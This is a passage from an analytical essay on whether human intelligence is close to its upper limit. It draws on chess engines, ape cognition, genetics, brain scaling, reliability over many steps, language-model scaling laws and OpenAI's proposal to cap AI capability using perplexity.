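Newer networks are somewhat stronger. On the scale that rates Ruoss's network at 2299, *Chessformer* (2026) reports 2374 for a Leela network that picks a move directly, and 2466 when the network compares the positions that follow each legal move. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) gained about 17 more points by having the version that picks a move directly play against itself without search. They call the networks masters rather than grandmasters because online ratings run higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. They know of only one result against a person outside online play, a 5–0 win over someone rated a little above 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

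Most of the programs' lead over people therefore does come from search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, shows how much it adds to one small network, on a scale based on games against Stockfish 13:

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Each tenfold increase in search adds fewer points than the one before, as the comparison with polishing a ball predicts. But part of the slowdown may come from draws, which rose from 24% of games without search to 56% at the highest search setting.

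But people search too. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters seldom examined more than about a hundred positions before choosing a move. A fair comparison would let the network search about as much, and a hundred searches add about 800 points to the rating of Braun's network. This shows that a program can gain a lot from a human amount of search, though not that it understands chess better than a grandmaster.

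Sometimes a network evaluates a position more accurately than a program that searches far more. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that lets the losing side hold out indefinitely. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its own side as ahead by the equivalent of seven pawns. The paper's network, without any search, assigned 93% probability to the only move that drew and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Strong human players also recognise fortresses, so people are capable of this kind of understanding.

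How a program finds a better move doesn't matter for measuring headroom, because the move was also available to people, but it does matter for the conversion ratio. Braun's network learned from 3.25 million games, about 30 times the roughly 110,000 that someone would play at ten games a day for thirty years. Chess therefore shows that people are far from the limit of skill, but not that programs learn more efficiently. Whether fast search should count as intelligence is a separate dispute.

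### Beyond the board

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and both players can see the whole board. A program can practise against itself millions of times at little cost and know exactly how each game ended. Few people work under such conditions. *Superhuman isn't well specified* contrasts chess, where programs are plainly superhuman, with radiology, where the meaning of the word is much less clear.

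Chess may also exaggerate human limitations, because brains did not evolve to play it. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one in the game, and it is far slower than the computer it runs on. A person playing chess may be doing something similar. If so, people could be far from perfect at chess but close to the limit at much older skills, which do not include science and engineering.

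Across the four games, the gap between the best human play and perfect play seems to grow with the number of possibilities. People play noughts and crosses perfectly, one person came close in checkers, and nobody is close in chess or Go. Most practical problems have far more possibilities than Go, but the pattern may not hold for them, because four games are a small sample and chance or chaos limits what anyone can achieve at some tasks.

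David Manheim, a researcher who studies risks from AI, distinguishes domains where people can understand superhuman play once they see it from domains where they might not. Go openings mostly seem understandable, since professionals improved by studying the programs. The evidence from chess is mixed. The grandmasters in Schut's experiment learned from AlphaZero, but *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that human ideas fit only part of what a strong network does. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of its calculation, but only 50–65% in the later stages, which contribute more to its strength.

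Some chess endings are harder still to understand. Computers have calculated perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. Strong players can check that each move is legal and that the last one is checkmate, but for long stretches they can't find a plan they could use in their own games. If much of science or strategy is like this, people could watch a machine succeed repeatedly without improving the way the Go professionals did.

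## Could there be a level above people, as people are above apes?

People are a level above chimpanzees because they can do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all, not just the same things faster or more often. A chimpanzee could watch someone read a newspaper every morning for any number of years and never find out what reading is.

If intelligence rises by levels, it could have an upper limit while people remained far below it. If three levels separated people from the best possible mind, for example, premise 2 of the smoothness argument (that a bound exists) would be true, but premise 3 (that people are near it) would be false. Nobody has seen a mind a level above people, so the case for one rests mostly on how people reached their own level.

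### The first species to get there

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Evolution changes brains over hundreds of thousands of years, but people went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000 years. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species intelligent enough to start a civilization would have done so before evolution could make it much more intelligent.

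On Bostrom's account, people began building cities long before evolution had run out of improvements, which answers the defence that any long process of gradual improvement ends close to perfection. But if the minimum intelligence for civilization is very high, a species near it could also be near the maximum for any mind. The timing is also a problem for Bostrom's account. People with brains about as large as ours lived 300,000 years ago, and for most of the time since then they neither farmed nor built towns, so intelligence alone cannot have been enough for civilization.

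Evolution also worked under limits that engineers do not share. *Plenty of room above us* calls human ability a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" and attributes its limits to slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through the birth canal. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, according to a passage from Bostrom in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. A gorilla has only 30 billion neurons to a person's 86 billion, and still has to eat for about eight hours a day.

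Slow neurons make thinking slow, but they don't obviously make a learner need more evidence, so they may have little effect on the conversion ratio. Brain size probably does affect it. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on culture and AI, points out that larger artificial networks learn more from the same data, and suggests the same is true of brains. If so, a larger skull might have made people more efficient learners.

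### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says people usually picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues a long way to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell which man was the genius.

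Some genetic evidence supports this. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) reports that two people differ at about one in every 1,000 positions in their DNA, while a person and a chimpanzee differ at about one in 100.

When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about minds the size of planets. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias, a blog on rationality, shows a weakness in his reasoning. Mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so if sharing these parts put two minds close together on the line, a mouse would be close to Einstein too. The right-hand side of the line is also not based on measurement, so it shows what Yudkowsky believes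 about the room above people but gives no independent reason to believe it.

Katja Grace argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will pass from the dullest human level to the brightest almost overnight. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars are slow because something in them is broken, such as a fuel tank. Fixing one might take an afternoon even if designing a rocket car might take two centuries, so someone building a car from scratch can't infer from the yard that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

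Harmful mutations could produce the same pattern in people. Each generation adds new mutations and natural selection removes only some, so brains with the same design will always vary in how well they work. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and that AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person years ago without then quickly surpassing those of living people.

Her analogy removes one reason to expect that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's. If he was a copy of the human design with few faults, the gap between him and other people shows how much faults can damage the design, not how much anyone could improve it. The analogy does not support a ceiling, though, and she thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely.

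Alexander accepts that mutations matter but doubts that they explain everything. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he considers other reasons why programs so often take decades to cross the human range. One is that people may differ in how much of their brainpower they can apply to unnatural tasks such as chess. But drivers also vary widely, and driving relies on the ancient skills of seeing and steering. Another is that programs may be superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, and only average out to a human level. He finds it odd that the average would fall within the human range so often.

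So he considers whether the human range is enormous. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. He tries to check this against the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size predicted from its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 points against 2), and the data don't show which comparison is right.

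A wide human range would count against the smoothness argument. Near a ceiling, small changes make almost no difference. If small genetic differences can put Einstein as far above an average person as that person is above a chimpanzee, returns had not started to shrink by the time evolution reached people. Alexander draws a similar conclusion about AI. If the human range is wide, AI might take a long time to cross it, but intelligence would be easy to scale up.

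### Toddlers and chimpanzees

The case for another level would be stronger if people had surpassed apes just by having more general intelligence. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this explanation in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze. If the explanation were right, the children should have done better on both kinds.

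| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

Overall, the children were no better than the chimpanzees with objects, but they were far better at learning from other people. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human children have a special ability to absorb a culture, and that their other abilities develop from it. They also mention that the human speciality may instead be reasoning about things nobody can see, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better at some physical tasks that involved hidden causes.

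The test may be too coarse to rule out a difference in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and got results largely similar to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for birds. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* warns that researchers have rarely checked whether such tests measure what they are meant to or give consistent results when repeated. The test also compared chimpanzees who were ten years old on average with toddlers who still had most of their development ahead of them.

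### How much did culture do?

In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, argues that people prosper because they copy one another and each generation adds a little to what it inherits, so a group ends up knowing far more than any member could have worked out. For example, European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where Inuit families lived comfortably, because the explorers had not inherited the knowledge of how to hunt the local animals or make the right clothes.

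*Limits to Learning* goes further, calling the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and people "small to none". Counting to a hundred seems easy only because somebody teaches us how. The Romans used their clumsy numerals for centuries without inventing the digits children now learn at school, and there is no reason to think they were less intelligent than we are.

"Small to none" is too strong. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She was ahead of him on many early tests but never learned to speak, while he began to copy her noises. Growing up among people was not enough, because Gua's brain wasn't prepared to learn what they had to teach. *Limits to Learning* itself accepts that evolution adapted human brains to learn from others. *Why are there so many explanations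 for primate brain evolution?* also points out that large brains and group living both have serious disadvantages, so the theory's supporters need to explain why they would evolve just to let animals exchange information.

If culture accounts for most of the gap between apes and people, that gap is a poor guide to what a bigger or better brain would achieve. This would help the smoothness argument, because no one could then argue that since a threefold increase in brain size produced science, another should produce something as far beyond science as science is beyond what apes can do.

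The idea that people surpass apes because they copy knowledge better weakens the argument in two other ways. First, someone who thinks people and chimpanzees are about equally good at individual learning, and that people are near the bound, must accept that chimpanzees are near it too. The conversion ratio would then not distinguish a species that builds telescopes from one that doesn't. Second, if a better way of copying knowledge was enough to produce a new level, machines that copy knowledge more completely than people do might produce another.

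### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argues that there can be no level above people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can create and understand any explanation that any mind could.

He compares this with other cases in which a gradual improvement suddenly gives a system unlimited reach. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, so a fixed set of them eventually becomes unworkable. Ten digits and a rule about their position can be used to write any whole number. A new notation could be more compact, but it couldn't express any whole number that the digits can't. Computers made a similar jump. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can.

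Applied to minds, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a mind does, a computer could do by running the right program.
2. People can follow any program step by step, and can also invent new explanations and criticise them.
3. A mind that can do this for some subjects can extend it to any subject, because it can also invent new concepts and languages.
4. So no other mind could have an explanation that is permanently beyond people. It could only think faster or remember more, and people can get more speed and memory from computers.

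Deutsch expects knowledge to grow without end. His argument therefore differs from Chollet's, but it leads to a similar conclusion about superintelligence.

Step 2 is easy to grant in a weak sense. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* notes that a person could carry out any AI program with pencil and paper. The article estimates that the person would be about a quadrillion times slower than the machine, so one second of the machine's thought would take them about 32 million years. They would not need to understand what the program was doing. The philosopher John Searle made that point with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules.

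Deutsch claims that people could come to understand whatever the machine understood, which is a stronger claim than that they could carry out the same steps. He may well be right once somebody has found the explanation and broken it into lessons. A student can now learn general relativity in a year or so, but finding it took Einstein most of a decade, and he had two centuries of work since Newton to build on. Discovery involves searching among an enormous number of ideas, most of them wrong. A machine that could find in a week an explanation that would take people 10,000 years to find would be far more capable in practice, even if the two were equal in principle.

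The very long chess endings are a harder test of Deutsch's view, because strong players can check the winning moves but see no plan in them. Deutsch could reply that there is no explanation to find, and that the computer only has a table of results. If so, a mind can depend on knowledge that never becomes an explanation, and the claim that people can understand any explanation doesn't cover everything a superior mind might do.

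Chimpanzees also pose a problem for Deutsch's argument. If a chimpanzee fails to understand algebra because it lacks memory and attention, then differences in amount can produce a difference in level, and a machine's extra memory and speed might produce another. If it fails because it is not a universal explainer, Deutsch needs to say what people have that it lacks, and nobody has yet identified it. His argument makes it plausible that nothing is permanently beyond human understanding, but it does not show that people would keep up with such a machine.

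### How good could a brain get?

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that people have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". He thinks the main obstacle is wiring. In a network where every unit connects to every other, doubling the units from ten to twenty raises the number of one-way connections from 90 to 380. Real brains are far more sparsely connected, but wiring still takes up a growing share of the space as they get larger. White matter, which consists mostly of long connecting fibres, makes up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35% in a person. In a primate with a 3,000 cm³ brain, roughly twice the size of ours, it would make up about half, and signals would have further to travel.

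In Hofman's model, the human brain's processing power would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present size, and people now have about two thirds of that peak power. He also cites a 1995 study by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, who put the human brain 20–30% below the optimum. If these figures measured the conversion ratio, the best possible brain's ratio would be 1.25 to 1.5 times ours, which is close to what Chollet has in mind.

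Cochrane and colleagues estimated how much information a brain could process per second, which is a kind of speed. Hofman's peak is the brain size at which the parts outside the neocortex (the folded outer layer) would reach their largest volume, 366 cm³. The anatomist Heinz Stephan and colleagues published volumes in 1981 that put those parts at about 90 cm³ in a chimpanzee and 245 cm³ in a person. By this measure, people have 2.7 times the power of a chimpanzee, and the best possible brain would have 1.5 times the power of a person. That step is smaller than the one from chimpanzees to people, but not negligible. However, few psychologists would accept the volume of the brain stem and cerebellum as a measure of intelligence.

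Hofman also thinks that neither energy supply nor childbirth sets the maximum size of the brain, though people often cite both limits as evidence that intelligence could rise above the human level. He reports that heat and energy alone would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times larger. Even so, the need for energy could have stopped brains growing long before it made further growth impossible. An ancestor with a slightly larger brain had to find more food, and if the extra intelligence did not make up for that, growth would have stopped well short of the best size.

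All these estimates assume that neurons are arranged much as they are now. Hofman acknowledges that evolution might produce new structures, and an engineer would not have to use neurons at all.

### Ten thousand genetic coin tosses

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who also works on genetics, thinks there is far more room, even without changing the design. Coin tosses illustrate his argument. If you toss 100 fair coins, the average result is 50 heads, with a standard deviation of 5, so all heads would be 10 standard deviations above the average. With 10,000 coins, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is only 50, so all heads would be 100 standard deviations above the average. The distance from the average to the maximum grows in proportion to the number of coins, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

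Hsu estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount. If each were a fair coin flip, with heads as the better version, a person with all heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu places the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the quickest minds of the 20th century, at about 6 standard deviations above average. That would be about 300 more heads than average, when the most possible is 5,000 more. Chance will never produce the maximum. Among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the luckiest would be a little under 7 standard deviations above average.

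A gain of 100 standard deviations, at 15 points each, is the source of the IQ above 1,000 in Hsu's popular article for Nautilus, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*. His 2014 paper also arrives at 100 standard deviations, but only by ignoring how common each variant is. Elsewhere in the paper, he proposes that the harmful versions are fairly rare, which implies a smaller maximum. In his example, each has a frequency of 10%, so an average person would carry 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 30. Removing all 1,000 would raise IQ by 33 standard deviations, to about 600.

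This version also fits Grace's rocket cars. The ideal person would have no new abilities built in, only the common, working version of every part. The dispute is over how much better a brain without faults would be.

Hsu's best evidence comes from farming. After more than 100 generations of selection, maize bred for high oil content differs from maize bred for low oil content by 32 times the original population's standard deviation. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. Breeders can therefore go far beyond anything in the original population. But a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so there is a ceiling on how often she can lay. Nobody could have found that ceiling by measuring the small differences between wild hens.

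Extrapolating to people is even riskier. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants. Within that range, each variant removed may add about the same amount of ability. If the gains began to shrink at 800 variants and had almost stopped by 600, the data would look the same, because nobody has so few. Hsu gives good reasons for expecting gene effects to add up among ordinary people, but they are weak evidence about a person 30 standard deviations away from them.

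Variants also often affect more than one trait. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), mocks the idea that anyone could turn every gene for intelligence up to its maximum and get a superhuman. On the blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander says Myers's best point is that 10,000 genes would be half the human genome and must affect much else in the body. Hsu's figure counts variants, and several can belong to one gene, but the worry remains. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues, 2017) bases its model on the facts that variants affecting one trait often affect others and that selection holds many traits near a middle value. Some variants that lower intelligence may persist because they help with something else. Breeders have made broiler chickens more than four times as large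 since 1957, and many of the birds now have leg and heart problems.

The last difficulty is the unit of measurement. Hsu admits that IQ scores may mean nothing in this range. A figure of 33 standard deviations, like the IQ of 10,000, measures only rarity, so the difference in ability could be vast or modest.

Despite these objections, the most intelligent people born so far are probably not the most intelligent people possible. Von Neumann had only a small part of the genetic luck that was available, and it would be surprising if gains stopped exactly at the best person chance has produced so far. We can't yet tell from genetics whether the most intelligent possible person would be a level above von Neumann or just somewhat quicker and more often right.

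## Does a small remaining gap mean a small remaining advantage?

If the most intelligent mind possible were only somewhat quicker than von Neumann and somewhat more often right, Premise 3 would be true. Whether it follows that "any improvement is marginal", as Chollet says, depends on how we measure the remaining gap and on what closing it would make possible.

### Round enough for what?

Polishing a ball from 99% round to 99.9% round raises its roundness by less than one percentage point. But it reduces the ball's error, meaning its deviation from a perfect sphere, from 1% to 0.1%, which is a tenfold improvement. Further polishing could reduce the error tenfold again.

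In 2004 NASA launched Gravity Probe B, a satellite carrying four spinning quartz balls, to test general relativity's prediction that the rotating Earth drags space around with it. This would tilt the axis of a spinning ball in orbit by about 39 thousandths of an arcsecond a year, roughly the width of a human hair seen from 400 metres. A slightly lopsided ball also drifts for reasons unrelated to relativity, which would have hidden the effect. Engineers therefore polished each 38 mm ball to within about 10 nanometres of a perfect sphere, or some 40 layers of atoms.

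The rules of pool allow a ball to be about 0.13 mm too wide or too narrow, which is 0.2% of its width. If a ball's width varied by that much, it would be about 99.8% round, compared with 99.99997% for the balls on the satellite. That last 0.2% doesn't matter in pool, but the experiment was impossible without it. Even in the experiment, roundness eventually stopped being the problem. The team hoped to measure the dragging effect to within 1% but managed only 19%, mainly because of patches of electric charge on the balls and their housings, which more polishing would not have removed.

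The choice of scale also affects how AI progress looks. For years, companies compared language models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The gain was less than four points, but it closed more than half the distance to the ceiling.

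Chollet could reply that roundness stands for the conversion ratio, and that a small difference in this ratio has little effect. A learner with a ratio 5% higher needs about 19 examples where another needs 20, which would rarely matter. If needing fewer examples were the only advantage of a better mind, the last step of his argument would be sound. But if both learners get the same 20 examples, the better one should make fewer mistakes afterwards, and in some kinds of work mistakes matter most.

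### One mistake in a hundred steps

If a job has *n* steps, a worker gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job, then the chance of success is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A worker who is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing a job of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the worker has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows jobs about ten times as long, however close to perfect the worker already is. On short jobs, though, further cuts soon make almost no difference.

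This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody can correct them. Suppose every mistake comes from misreading the instructions at the start, which one worker does once in a hundred jobs and another once in a thousand. Each job is then entirely right or entirely wrong. The workers get 99% and 99.9% of their 100-step jobs right, so the better worker's advantage is again less than one percentage point.

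Correcting mistakes also narrows the gap. If both workers notice and fix nine out of ten of their mistakes, their success rates on 100 independent steps rise from 37% and 90% to 90% and 99%. Working in groups can help even more. If three people are each 99% reliable and take a majority vote at every step, the vote is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the group completes 97% of its 100-step jobs, compared with 90% for one worker who is 99.9% reliable.

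People already check one another's work in hospitals, cockpits and laboratories, so a machine that is slightly more reliable than a person may have little advantage over a well-run team. But a team vote corrects a mistake only if most members don't share it. Checkers masters misjudged one position for 97 years, and a vote among them would have confirmed the error.

In a 2025 paper, Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out long tasks made of very easy steps, in this case looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Larger models completed more steps before failing, even when smaller ones had made no mistakes on the first step. Models also became more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from included their own earlier ones, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. For the others, small differences in reliability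 mattered even more than the simple calculation implies.

### The floor under a language model's error

Language models are the best-measured case of polishing, because their makers track how much error remains as the models grow. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns "chocolate" 10%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If it assigns 20%, the loss is 1.6. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

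No predictor can bring the loss down to zero, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. A sentence that begins "I like", for example, might continue with "cheese" or with something else. The loss that a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible error of the text.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses. They named their main model Chinchilla, and the formula usually goes by the same name:

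*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N<sup>α</sup>* + *B* / *D<sup>β</sup>*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the floor, or irreducible error. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, about 0.25 above the floor. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which takes about a hundred times the computation, the loss would be 1.81, about 0.12 above the floor. The total loss would fall by 6%, but the reducible part would fall by half.

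The floor is uncertain because nobody can observe it. Researchers estimate it by extending a curve beyond the models they have trained. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best fit. The paper examines the Rashomon effect, in which quite different constants fit the same data about equally well.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2022 constants and could not. Hoffmann's team had stopped its search too early and rounded the results in a way that skewed the formula's predictions. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. The new estimate of the floor is 1.82. With the old constants, the formula predicts a loss slightly below that for the tenfold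 larger model, which would be impossible if the new estimate is right.

The broad pattern is better established than the estimate of the floor. With the new constants, the tenfold increase still cuts the total loss by about 4% and the part above the floor by about 56%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

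A small fall in loss can come from a large gain in ability. For example, a 1,000-token proof might be routine except for one token that reveals the key idea. If one model gives that token a probability of 1% and another gives it 90%, their losses on it differ by ln 90, or about 4.5, but their average losses over the whole proof differ by only 0.0045, about 0.25% of a typical average loss. Yet the first model would hardly ever find the proof, while the second nearly always would. A model could achieve the same fall in average loss by memorising telephone numbers, so the size of the fall doesn't show how much ability the model has gained.

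### People and models at guessing text

In 1951 Claude Shannon measured how well people predict English by asking them to guess a text one letter at a time. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on each letter instead, to measure their confidence as well, and found a loss of about 1.3 bits per letter. If a token is about four characters long, Chinchilla's loss is 0.7 bits per character and the 2022 estimate of the floor is 0.6. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but people seem to be much further from the floor than Chinchilla was.

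In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested this more directly by having people and models predict the next token in the same web pages. People's first guess was right about 29% of the time, and those who spent the longest on the task did no better than the rest. A model with 125 million parameters, which was tiny even then, did better than they did.

People are far from the ceiling on this task. But a model of that size could barely write a coherent page, and nobody would call it more intelligent than the people it beat. People use language to understand one another and seldom practise giving exact odds on the next piece of a word. Predicting text well is therefore not the same as being intelligent, and it is a poor way to compare people with machines.

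### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has nevertheless proposed using perplexity to limit how far machines get ahead of people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

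The yardstick comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler step of training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are the same skill, since a good predictor needs to store only what it fails to predict. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

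Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). These losses were measured on code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. As the loss fell by about a fifth, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open problems in mathematics.

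If the numbers measured roundness, the newest model would be only slightly rounder than GPT-3.5, yet it can do far more. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

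No one knows how much further the loss can fall, either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. OpenAI's models have covered about half of the distance from GPT-3.5's loss to the floor if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, and a quarter if it is 0.2.

Progress has sped up lately, whereas the polishing comparison implies that it should slow down. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI testing group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This doesn't show that returns to effort are growing, because OpenAI may have put in much more effort. Raschka would like to see the same losses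 plotted against the computation used in training, which would help to show whether returns are growing. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the attempt to find a shared measure and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and he stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*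 (Lorica, 2026) summarises two problems that Kaplan raises: a limit on loss would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

Two models can have the same loss and very different abilities, because loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more capable.

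In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) as it did at the frontier of these models. So even if machines were close to the limit of how well text can be predicted, they could keep improving at other things.

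The measure would not be hard to game. Larsen and colleagues note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within a limit while becoming more capable.

Even honest developers get different losses if they split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in eight. The loss is ln 8, or 2.08, if the word is a single token, but it averages 1.04 per token if the word is two. Manheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. A limit would have to use loss per character or correct for the difference in some other way.

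Perplexity also provides no useful human baseline for measuring a machine's lead, because small models that could do little useful work already predicted text better than people.

### Differences among very able people

If extra intelligence were worth little near the top, exceptionally able people would achieve about as much as very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, allows a test of this. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam meant for students about to enter university, because ordinary school tests were too easy to tell the best of them apart.

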